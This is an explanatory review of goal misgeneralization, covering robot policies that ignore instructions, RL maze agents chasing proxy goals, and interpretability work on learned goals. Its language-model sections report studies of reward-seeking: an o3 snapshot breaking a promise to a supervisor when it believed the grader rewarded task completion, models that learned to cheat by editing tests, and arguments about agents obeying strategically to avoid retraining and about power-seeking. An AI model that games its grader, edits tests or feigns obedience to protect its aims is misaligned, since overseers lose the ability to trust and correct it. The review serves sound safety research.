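Policies can also score well on real benchmarks without being told the goal. *LangForce* (2026) trained a robot policy with the instructions hidden. It succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy that received the instructions. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the camera image was usually enough to identify the task.

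A table comparing the rooms Robot 2 was told to reach with the rooms it reached shows that it favours A, but not why. The robot may be drawn to room A itself, or it may return there whenever a door sticks. To find out, a tester has to change either the command or the robot's surroundings and keep everything else the same.

### Swapping the goal in the same state

The simplest test is to start the robot from the same state many times and change only the command. Any difference in behaviour beyond random variation must then come from the command.

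Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran this test on vision-language-action models in *When Vision Overrides Language*. They used scenes from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with new instructions that the robot could carry out in those scenes. One model, π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, succeeded 96.9% of the time on the original tasks and 51.7% of the time on the same tasks with no instruction. With a new instruction, it completed the requested task on 13.2% of attempts and the scene's old training task on 60.9%. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed the requested task on 0.4% of attempts and the old one on 78.6%.

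A robot that fails after its instruction is swapped may lack the skill for the new task. To check this, Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from one group of scenes. The average success rate of three models on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. The models therefore had the skill in many of the runs they had failed, and the old object had drawn the arm away. Lack of skill may still explain much of the remaining 60% failure rate.

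The same models can do well when their training scenes don't reveal the task. In one part of LIBERO, ten tasks share a single kitchen, so only the instruction identifies the task. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which OpenVLA-OFT completed the swapped task in 97% of episodes in that kitchen. A policy that follows commands in one setting may therefore ignore them in another.

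A successful swap shows that the command affects the outcome, but it doesn't show what the robot is aiming for. The charger-seeking robot from the opening example would pass every swap between rooms if each desk stood beside a charger.

### Changing the goal during a run

*DeRail* (2026) tested what happens when the instruction changes partway through a run, when the robot may be closer to finishing a task than it was at the start. In the shared LIBERO kitchen, π0.5 completed the new task 90.0% of the time when the change came at step 10, but only 34.4% when it came at step 25. On a set of tasks based on CALVIN, its success rate was 5.8% when the change came between steps 15 and 21.

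The testers deleted the robot's planned movements and any stored context when they switched the instruction, so it wasn't just finishing what it had already planned. In one example, the gripper was close to a bowl when the instruction changed to turning on the stove, and the robot completed the bowl task anyway. In its training data, a gripper that close to an object almost always went on to grasp it. Even after extra training on the instruction "remain still", policies often failed to stop when they received it partway through a task.

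A late switch also leaves the robot in positions it never practised for the new task, so a low score could reflect missing skill. The correction proposed in *DeRail* helps to separate the two explanations. It asks the policy for the movement it would make under the new instruction and under an interfering one, then exaggerates the difference:

corrected movement = new + w · (new − interfering).

Suppose the policy would move the gripper 3 cm toward the bowl under the old instruction and 2 cm toward it under the new one. With w = 3, the corrected movement is 2 + 3 × (2 − 3) = −1, so the gripper moves away from the bowl by 1 cm. The full method identifies the interfering tasks by comparing the gripper's position with recorded demonstrations. It raised π0.5's success rate on the CALVIN tasks from 5.8% to 54.6% without retraining, so the policy could already complete about half of these tasks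 but was still doing the wrong one.

A robot that is following a new command may still be slow to switch tasks, for example because it first has to put down a bowl it is carrying. A tester therefore has to allow a reasonable time for the switch and record which task the robot eventually completes.

### Leaving the goal empty

Giving an agent an empty command shows what it does by default. Jang and colleagues gave six robot policies an empty instruction in 200 starting states. They counted a robot as holding still only if its arm stayed within 5 cm of its starting position and touched nothing. No policy held still in any episode, and five of them completed a kitchen task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes.

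The likely reason is that the training data never showed the robot waiting. Every example paired an instruction with a demonstration of the task, and some developers had removed the moments when the arm stood still.

A robot's default behaviour doesn't necessarily interfere when there is a real command. With two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T model, the instruction determined which task the robot did but not whether it moved. If Robot 2 drove to A on an empty command, that would fit the idea that A attracts it, but it wouldn't prove that this attraction causes its errors on the way to B.

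Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction did not prevent these unwanted starts in any of the six policies. A filter prevented them in five by blocking all movement when the policy's first planned actions nearly matched those for an empty instruction. Jang and colleagues also retrained GR00T to hold still when it received no task. It then completed no tasks on such inputs, but its arm often drifted.

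### Giving an impossible goal

Giving a robot a command it can't carry out tests whether it checks its instructions against the situation. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of when robots should decline, includes requests that involve a missing object, an ability the robot lacks, contradictory requirements or a false assumption about the scene.

When Jang and colleagues asked the two GR00T models to do impossible tasks with objects that were present, the robots completed a different task in 61% to 73% of episodes. GR00T had been trained to hold still on empty and meaningless inputs, but it still started to act when the task was impossible. It had apparently learned to recognize inputs that contained no task without learning to recognize impossible tasks.

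This test can show that a policy turns any instruction into a familiar task. It can't show whether the policy failed to notice the problem or noticed it and had no trained way to refuse. A substitute action also isn't always a sign of a competing goal, because moving the bowl could be a reasonable guess at what an odd request about the bowl meant.

### Separating the goal from its usual cues

None of these tests would expose the robot that confuses desks with chargers. For that, the tester has to move one without the other.

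Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six robot policies by recording where the gripper first closed. They first swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, keeping the instruction the same. Five policies closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

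A robot that returns to the old place might be responding to the scene or to the instruction, since both are associated with it. To separate these cues, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. Three of the policies still went to where the scene's original task had been, so the instruction had little effect. π0.5 and two related models mostly went to where the newly named object had stood in training, even though it was now somewhere else. These models responded to the instruction, but they treated the object's name as the name of a location.

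A robot that does this would appear to follow its commands in any test that keeps objects in their usual places. A tester can only separate cues that someone has thought of, and a result that rules out one unintended goal may leave several others possible.

### The first goal-misgeneralization experiments

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem. The work appeared at a conference in 2022 under a name borrowed from Rohin Shah and colleagues, who studied the same failure that year. None of the agents had a goal input. Each trained on a single reward, which was correct, in games that generated a new level for every run:

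- *CoinRun.* The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end.
- *Cheese in a maze.* The cheese was always in the top right corner during training. With the cheese elsewhere, the agent went to the corner.
- *Shape or colour.* An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.
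- *Keys and chests.* The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest needed a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

These agents stayed competent. The CoinRun agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies on its way to the wrong place. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) stresses that this is different from an agent that stops working, because better planning can help an incompetent agent but may make an agent with a wrong goal more effective at pursuing it.

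Langosco and colleagues also tried to identify what the CoinRun agent was pursuing. The coin had always been beside a wall, so the agent might have been seeking the wall. When they made the wall passable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 runs that reached it. Yet the critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall. So the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, although both were trained on the same reward.

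They offered a formal version of the test as well. It compares how well two kinds of explanation predict a route τ: that the agent is seeking some reward R, or that it is following a fixed rule with no goal. If the first explanation predicts the route better, the probability of each candidate goal is

P(R|τ) ∝ P(τ|R) · P(R).

In a small grid, this method assigned a 99.99% probability of goal-seeking to an agent that travelled to the goal's old location, and 7% to an agent that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The method requires a list of possible goals and their prior probabilities, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger.

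### Adding situations that tell goals apart

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, but the share needed differs between tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three similar maze games and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and a substitute led to different places. When trained on randomly chosen levels, agents in two of the games kept pursuing the substitute until this share reached about 10%, while in the third game 1% was enough to prevent this.

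A theorem shows why rare exceptions may not help. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the desk and charger are in different places in 1% of training buildings. A robot that always goes to the charger then loses at most 0.01 in average reward. Training that ends within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore produce that robot. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result for training that never separates the two goals. Both results show only that training may produce the wrong goal.

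Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead chose training levels by *regret*, which is the best return anyone could get in a level minus the return the agent gets:

regret = max over π′ of V(π′) − V(π).

A robot that seeks chargers has no regret in a building where the charger is beside the desk, and high regret where the two are apart. Giving the robot more practice in high-regret buildings means it more often sees layouts that separate the goals it confuses, even if the trainer doesn't know which goals those are. A second theorem shows that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum can't score much below the best policy on any mix of the available levels.

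Practical versions of the method were more robust than training on random levels in most tests. When given the exact best possible return, the most flexible version remained robust in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. When it used estimated returns, it did worse than training on random levels in the keys-and-chests game. The agent rarely got a high score by chance in the informative levels, so the estimates understated its regret there.

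The method also can't amplify informative levels that never occur, unless the trainer can create them by editing other levels, and it needs a reward that remains correct in the informative levels. *What is inner alignment?*, an essay on learned goals that differ from the intended one, likewise says that retraining in general can correct a learned goal only if the trainer can reliably score behaviour in the new situation.

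When training leaves the goal open, agents still don't behave randomly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek one coloured shape, or one and then another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. To check whether its choices were consistent, they gave every object a score and modelled the probability of choosing X over Y as

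1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y)).

If X's score is 2 higher than the other object's, for example, the agent should choose X about 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found with the yellow gem, so a developer can't assume which cue an agent will follow. Agents were also still somewhat drawn to features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. A policy's last training goal is therefore an unreliable guide to what it will pursue in a new environment.

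### Looking for goals inside the network

Behavioural tests can miss situations in which a hidden goal would control what the agent does, so researchers have also looked for goals in the network itself. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the cheese-seeking agents from the 2021 work. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the top right corner split, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, and it was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was near. The agent seems to have learned both goals, with the layout influencing which one it pursued.

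The network has 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers about halfway through, and in 11 of them the high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used these 11 grids, Mini and colleagues replaced their contents with values from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The grids therefore influence behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

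They then changed one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This redirected the agent without a goal input or retraining. The edit worked best for places near the route to the top right corner, and it never worked as well as moving the cheese, even when they edited all 11 grids. The network must therefore have other ways of tracking the cheese that they hadn't found.

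More recently, Zhang and colleagues traced two routes by which an instruction can affect a robot arm's movements in π0.5. One passes through the part of the network that processes the image, where the model can locate the named object. The other goes directly from the words to the movements. They blocked each route in turn in the test where the requested object had moved. By a strict count, the robot reached the object in 29 of 200 episodes with neither route blocked, 0 with the image route blocked, and 64 with the direct route blocked.

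The model was therefore already using the object's real position, but the direct route usually overrode that information and pulled the arm toward the old position. In the original scenes, the model still succeeded 199 times in 200 with the direct route blocked, because both routes guided the arm to the same place. Strengthening the image route while suppressing the direct one raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8% on a larger set of moved objects.

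A goal can also be present in one part of a network and have little effect on what the robot does. *DeRail* examined cases where different instructions produced almost the same movement in π0.5. It found that the instructions remained distinct throughout the language part of the model but became much harder to tell apart in the part that generates actions. Finding the commanded goal inside an agent therefore doesn't show that it governs behaviour. Changing the goal's representation and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly gives stronger evidence.

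### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

In a maze, a tester can move the cheese to see whether the agent is pursuing it. A language model's goal is harder to test. During training, a *grader*, usually an automated program, scores the model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, a model that aims to serve them behaves the same as one that aims for a high score.

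*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. The researchers trained it on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. In one set, for example, the grader rewards code that builds a list in a single expression, while users prefer a loop. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the model couldn't copy an example of an AI obeying the grader.

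Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been easier, but the model might have disbelieved them or recognized a test. The conflict between the two parties is also essential. A model that learned only that the grader likes single expressions might assume that users like them too, and write them to please the user. The measure is

gap = rate(grader wants X, user wants Y) − rate(grader wants Y, user wants X),

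where "rate" is how often the model writes style X. If the two copies do so 80% and 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A general liking for X would raise both rates and mostly cancel out.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, and averaged the results over three style choices and 14 coding tests. The gap in the grader's favour grew during training against all three. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the gaps changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but results on the other two were mixed.

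They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a task. Each copy had learned either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
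| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early snapshot and 68 in the late one. The late snapshot already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so the larger change was the drop to 9% when it believed that honesty would score well. Its honesty seems to have depended on that belief. In some runs, the model recalled both parties' wishes in its written reasoning and chose the grader's. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account, describes a simpler case in which a user asked a late snapshot for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

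To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but on three of four tests it showed the model trained to please users leaning slightly toward the grader. They also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained them on coding tasks. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one of these models, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

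The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, on mostly short coding tasks. Training on the documents also creates a new model, and the method assumes that this training changes only the intended beliefs. A small gap is hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to recall the documents during the task. The comparison covers only the parties named in the documents, so another influence, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, could be stronger than the grader. The gap would also be the same whether the model seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself or to protect some other goal from further training.

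## What redirectable skill implies about which goal takes control

A competent agent can still pursue a goal that nobody gave it. One might expect practice on many goals to prevent this, because an agent that always pursues the same outcome will usually fail to reach the goal it was given.

### Why varied goals favour using the goal input

Suppose a trainer draws each command uniformly at random from 512 goals, and reaching one goal rules out the others. An agent that always pursues the same goal succeeds on 1 run in 512, or about 0.2%. An agent that uses its goal input and reaches the commanded goal 60% of the time succeeds about 300 times as often, so training strongly favours it. Training also discourages a weaker bias towards one goal. If an otherwise perfect agent pursues a favourite goal on 5% of its runs, regardless of the command, its success rate drops by almost 5 percentage points.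 The bias would not lower its success rate if the trainer commanded only the favourite goal.

The 0.2% figure depends on both assumptions. CraftaxGC also has 512 goals, but one state can satisfy many of them, so an agent with a fixed routine would succeed more than 0.2% of the time there.

Relabeling gives a second reason for optimism. Suppose a robot drives to room A when told to go elsewhere, and the trainer relabels the run with room A as the goal. Q-learning then updates the value of those actions for that goal. The relabeled copy doesn't record why the robot went to A, so training on it can't reward a preference for A over other rooms. Instead, it turns a habit of going to A into skill at going there on command. This is an inference from the form of the update, not an experimental finding.

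On-policy training may work differently. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes reward as strengthening both a skill and the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations the model could have acted on in the same context. On that account, if a model succeeds for the wrong reason, training strengthens that reason.

Imitating relabeled runs also offers less protection, because its averaging step can carry a habit over to other goals. For example, suppose a robot turns left at a junction, toward room A, on 90% of its runs. Left turns lead to room B 30% of the time and right turns 60%. The rule that Eysenbach and colleagues proved gives left a weight of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and right a weight of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the robot still turns left 82% of the time when its goal is room B. If it chose using accurate Q-values, it would turn right every time.

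### An agent that obeys for reasons of its own

The argument so far compares an agent that uses its goal input with one that ignores it, but leaves out an agent that follows commands as a means to something else. For example, an agent might have a lasting aim of its own and know that failed commands lead to retraining, which could change that aim. To avoid that, it would carry out all 512 commands as well as it could. Its score would match that of a sincerely obedient agent, so training on the score alone would not favour either.

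*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) warned that training can produce a system that searches for ways to achieve its own objective, which may differ from the training objective. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training in order to gain power later.

The forum post *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that varied training should align an agent's goal with the training reward R. A "wrapper-mind" is an agent whose decisions all serve one fixed goal. The post argues that any substitute for R will differ from R in some environment, and that varied enough training will include that environment and correct the agent there. A very varied world also has too many situations for an agent to store a habit for each. The agent therefore needs some part that invents new habits as it goes, and training will push that part toward habits that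 serve R.

A long reply to the post separates how an agent is organized from what it pursues. Even a wrapper-mind could pursue a correlate of R, and a smart enough one would get through training just as well as one that pursued R. Each new training scenario contains information about R, but the agent can store that information as knowledge of the world without changing its goals. An agent could know the exact code of R and use it only to avoid further changes to itself.

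The disagreement is partly about timing. According to the post, the agent will likely be able to plan before it can manipulate its training, which gives updates time to bring its aim closer to R. According to the reply, an agent with general planning ability will probably already be able to escape or outpace its training. Neither includes an experiment. The theorem that flexible agents must have a world model doesn't settle this, since the agent would have one in either case.

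The objection applies poorly to a simulated robot arm trained with HER. To obey strategically, an agent has to represent the fact that it is being trained, have an aim that extends past the current episode, and connect its present score to that aim. The arm observes only a few positions and speeds, and its value function excludes anything after the episode ends. But a language model is trained on a lot of text about how people train language models. The contrastive-belief study of o3 found that behaviour increasingly favoured the grader as training went on, although *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

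An unwanted drive can survive training without any strategy on the agent's part if it doesn't reduce reward. If two routes to a desk are equally long, a robot that always takes the one past the charger loses no reward. A robot that delivers its parcel and then drives to the charger also loses none, provided the reward depends only on the delivery. Training on varied goals discourages a drive in proportion to how much the drive reduces success during training. A drive that did no harm in training could cause failures later, for instance when someone needs the robot to stay at the desk.

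### Many drives and no single goal

Both sides of that debate can describe an agent with one overriding goal. Behaviour might instead come from many learned drives, each active in certain contexts, a view known as shard theory. One drive might control the agent near a doorway and another near a charger, with no central goal directing either.

Much of the best case for this view appears in the same exchange. Explicit planning toward a goal is slow, and a simple habit often works as well in a familiar setting. Even *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* grants this. The reply adds that an agent can plan without being controlled by a planner. In an unfamiliar situation, its existing drives could trigger a planner to produce a new habit. The agent would then store that habit and carry on as before.

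*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* predicts when training will split an agent's behaviour in this way. It describes three patterns that can arise when training alternates between objectives: generalists, conditional policies and "strategy churn". Which one appears depends on how easily the agent can tell the training environments apart and how strongly training pushes it to use the same circuitry for all of them. A robot that delivers parcels by day and cleans by night could learn two separate policies if the light shows which shift it is on. If it can't tell, it might settle on a compromise or keep switching between the two policies as the training changes.

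Some of the agents examined so far fit this picture, such as the maze agent drawn to both the cheese and the corner, and π0.5, which has two competing routes from instruction to movement. But these networks are fairly small or specialized and probably couldn't have supported a long-term aim, so they are weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do.

If an agent's drives depend on context, the goal that governs it can change from one context to another, much as a bilingual person switches languages. A test in one context then reveals little about which goal will govern the agent in the next, and training may never have affected some of its drives. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related argument that exploration determines which of a language model's motivations the reward function ever evaluates. It treats a motivation as a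 high-level feature that the model uses to simulate a persona.

### Which traits spread in varied training

Researchers have begun to replace these arguments about selection with measurements. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, where it describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E[w · Δz]/w̄.

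Here z is the level of the trait in one individual, w is how many copies that individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term, selection, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the trait during copying.

Let z be 1 when a model's attempt at a problem includes a thought about what the grader wants, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 20% of attempts include such a thought and 60% of those succeed, compared with 40% of the rest. The overall success rate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44. If only successful attempts were copied into the next generation, the share with the trait would be 0.12/0.44, or 27%. The selection term gives the same increase of 7 percentage points, since Cov(w,z) is 0.12 − 0.44 × 0.2 = 0.032, and 0.032/0.44 = 0.073. The trait would spread this way even if thinking about the grader didn't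 help and only tended to accompany careful work.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the equation on features inside a language model during GRPO training on school maths problems. At the start, one feature was positively correlated with reward, one negatively and one hardly at all. The initial correlation indicated the direction selection would move each feature, but the size and course of the change varied. The features levelled off early while the model's accuracy kept improving, so a trait can stop spreading long before the skill it came with peaks.

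If two motivations always earn the same reward, selection doesn't separate them, and the outcome depends on where the model started. A motivation also gets more chances to be reinforced if the model already acts on it frequently. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates such "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

Variety changes this competition because a general strategy can gain from every environment. In a simple example, training consists of 1,000 updates, each of which multiplies the weight of the strategies it reinforces by 1.01. A general strategy starts with one-thousandth of the weight of a trick that works in only one environment. If training uses a single environment, both grow at the same rate and the ratio doesn't change. If the trainer splits the updates evenly among ten environments, each with its own trick, every trick grows by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰,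 or about 2.7, while the general strategy grows by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. The general strategy then ends with more than seven times the weight of any trick.

*Physics of RL* studies a fuller toy model of this kind, with reward-seeking as the general strategy. However unlikely reward-seeking was at the start, enough variety could make it dominant by the end. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability required multiplying the variety by about the same factor. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that the main condition for this is that an update in one environment strengthens the strategy in the others. The ten-environment example assumes this condition holds.

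In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a formal framework for such questions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several training pipelines and models. They hope such measurements will give the field common ground for testing the qualitative arguments that now dominate it.

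If variety works as *Physics of RL* suggests, the reassuring argument is weaker than it seems. Using the goal input is a general strategy, since it works for all 512 goals. For a language model, working out what the grader will reward is also a general strategy. More variety would strengthen both relative to narrow habits, but wouldn't by itself favor one over the other. The two strategies are hard to tell apart in the robot arm, because its grader checks only whether the object reached the goal in the input.

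Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seeking in a family of rival motivations that would all score about as well as possible in training. It also says these motivations are far from certain to arise, partly because techniques such as inoculation prompting can let a well-intentioned model score nearly as well.

### The goal input as a handle

If a capable agent contains a part that accepts goals, a developer might not need to worry about what training left there and could set it directly. John Wentworth makes this proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the name "Just Retarget the Search". It has three steps:

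1. Find the AI's internal concept for the intended target, such as "what the user intends".
2. Find the internal search process that looks for ways to achieve a target.
3. Rewire the search so that its target is that concept.

The proposal assumes that the AI has a usable concept of the target and that its search can take different targets. Wentworth argues for the second assumption by pointing to how people work. One office manager's tasks over two years included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and resolving neighbours' complaints about a party. The manager applied the same ability to find solutions to each task. Solving a hard problem also involves breaking it into smaller ones, and a search that calls itself on each smaller problem must constantly accept new targets.

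The proposal is attractive because the developer would set the search's target, so it would no longer matter which aim training happened to produce. The developer would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

One commenter objects that good search is rarely general. A chess engine is fast because it has learned to judge which positions lead to a win. Someone who wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible would have to replace those judgments, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Replying to a similar objection, Wentworth argues that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a rough estimate of how far away any destination is.

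Goal-conditioned training gives the reply some support. An agent with a value function Q(s,a,g) has a learned shortcut for every goal in the function's range, so it can change targets without losing speed. But that range is limited, as agents' difficulties with eight cubes and with unpractised regions show. The chess objection still applies to any target far from what the agent practised, and "what the user intends" might be such a target.

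Finding the concept is also difficult. *The pointer resolution problem* argues that an AI's concept of something people care about could be very fuzzy, and that developers would need tools to identify it reliably. Mini and colleagues only partly succeeded in redirecting a maze agent by editing its network, and the position of a piece of cheese is a much simpler concept than a user's intention.

### Who sets the goal

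In the comments on the proposal, Rohin Shah asks what happens to the part of the system that decides where to aim the search. An AI that sets its own subgoals has such a part, and redirecting the search on one subproblem would leave that part in place. Wentworth answers that the developer should set only the "outermost call", the top-level target that all the subproblems serve. Shah finds that architecture plausible but still expects most systems to rely more on habits tuned to their training.

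The same question arises for an agent with an explicit goal input, because several parties could supply the goal:

| Who sets the goal | What happens at the delivery robot | What perfect obedience achieves |
|---|---|---|
| A user | A member of staff enters "room 3" | The parcel arrives where staff want it |
| A planner | Software sends the robot to one waypoint after another | Whatever objective the planner has |
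| A goal proposer | Training software picks the room the robot has visited least | Practice |
| An intruder | Someone who has broken into the dispatch system enters "room 4" | The intruder gets the parcel |

The policy receives the same kind of input in all four rows. It can therefore pass every test of whether it follows its commanded goal while the larger system serves a planner's mistaken objective or a thief. Finding out which goal governs the whole system requires a separate test.

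Relabeling doesn't teach the policy to tell these sources apart. A relabeled record shows how to reach an outcome, but not who asked for it or whether they had the right to. Relabeling also pairs every run with a goal that the run fulfilled, so a dataset made only of such records contains no example of an agent correctly declining a goal. This again is an inference from how the data are built. The obvious remedy is a separate check on who may set goals, made before a goal reaches the policy.

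That check is harder with a language model because it usually has no separate goal input. The model receives the user's request as text, along with the developer's instructions, web pages and results from other programs, and has to infer which text to act on. A web page can contain a sentence worded as a command. If relabeling has taught the model to carry out any instruction it sees, it may be more skilful at following the wrong one. To learn whose instructions to follow, it needs examples in which the same words come from different sources and call for different responses.

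Reward also does not necessarily suppress planted behavior. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning greatly strengthened a planted habit of relying on an outsider's tool. The habit was rare at first, but it grew because the tool's correct answers earned reward.

### Retargetability and power-seeking

A flexible agent could also cause trouble while doing exactly what it is told, if most goals call for similar intermediate steps. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, makes this precise for decision-makers with a parameter θ, such as a goal or a utility function. Roughly, a decision-maker is *retargetable* from A to B if some rearrangement of θ turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.

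Suppose the robot is at a junction with one room to the left and three to the right. The user ranks the four rooms by numbering them 1 to 4 in any order, and the robot drives to the room with the highest number. Of the 24 possible rankings, 6 send the robot left and 18 send it right. Any ranking that sends it left becomes one that sends it right if the user swaps the left room's number with that of a room on the right. There are three rooms to swap with, so three times as many rankings send the robot right as left.

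The result doesn't require optimal choices. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the parameter is a number from 1 to 6, and the decision-maker picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. This decision-maker is retargetable even though it doesn't compare outcomes, and it picks B for five of the six settings. A "stubborn" decision-maker that always picks A is not retargetable.

The argument links larger sets to power because an agent with more options open can bring about more outcomes. In a game, a dead character can do nothing further, so most objectives favour staying alive. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the concern to training. If a training procedure can produce agents with many different aims, most of those aims might favour gaining power, and highly retargetable procedures may eventually train agents that seek power over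 people.

The theorem counts parameter settings without weighting them by how often each one occurs. If 90% of parcels are for the left-hand room, the robot turns left 90% of the time. Having more outcomes available also isn't always power in a worrying sense, as the three rooms on the right show. The tendency comes from the goals rather than from a hidden drive in the agent, so this robot turns left whenever the user ranks the left-hand room first.

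How much the result matters therefore depends on the goals people give. A robot told to "be in room 3" gets there in a minute, which ends the run, so it has little reason to gather resources or resist being switched off afterwards. It has more reason to do so if told to "keep every room supplied for the next year". A stubborn agent isn't necessarily safe either, since it could be fixed on the larger set.

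### After the goal proposer is gone

An agent trained for coverage has spent much of its practice seeking out rare situations. Whether it keeps doing so after training probably depends on which part of the system produced the push toward coverage.

Skew-Fit and MEGA put the drive toward rare places in the goal proposer, which is separate software. The policy only learns how to reach the goals it receives. If a builder deletes the proposer and a user enters "room 1", nothing left in the system ranks rare places above common ones, so the drive should end. The policy will be better at reaching unusual places than it would otherwise have been, but that skill doesn't give it a tendency to go to them.

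Other designs give less reason for confidence. A novelty bonus is part of the agent's reward, so training builds it into the learned values, and deleting the bonus changes nothing in the network until the agent trains again. In single-goal contrastive RL, according to Bastankhah and colleagues, places lose their attraction only as training updates their representations. If training stops before the agent has explored everything, some unfamiliar places may still resemble the goal and keep attracting the agent. When one language model both proposes and pursues goals, there is no separate proposer to delete.

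These are inferences from how each method works. The closest experimental evidence comes from Brown and Young, whose maze agents were still somewhat drawn to features of their first goal after training on a second. This shows that an attraction can outlast the training that created it. But their agents learned fixed goals in sequence and had no coverage objective, so the result doesn't show that an attraction created by a coverage objective would last too.

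To test this directly, a tester would train two agents for the same number of steps, one with goals from a coverage-seeking proposer and one with goals from a fixed list. The tester would then freeze both networks, remove the proposer and give both agents the same commands. If the first agent took more detours into rarely visited rooms, or wandered into them after reaching its goal, the drive to explore would have persisted without the proposer. The tester should use some commands in the proposer's format and some in the user's, because an agent that can tell the two apart may have learned to explore only for one of them.
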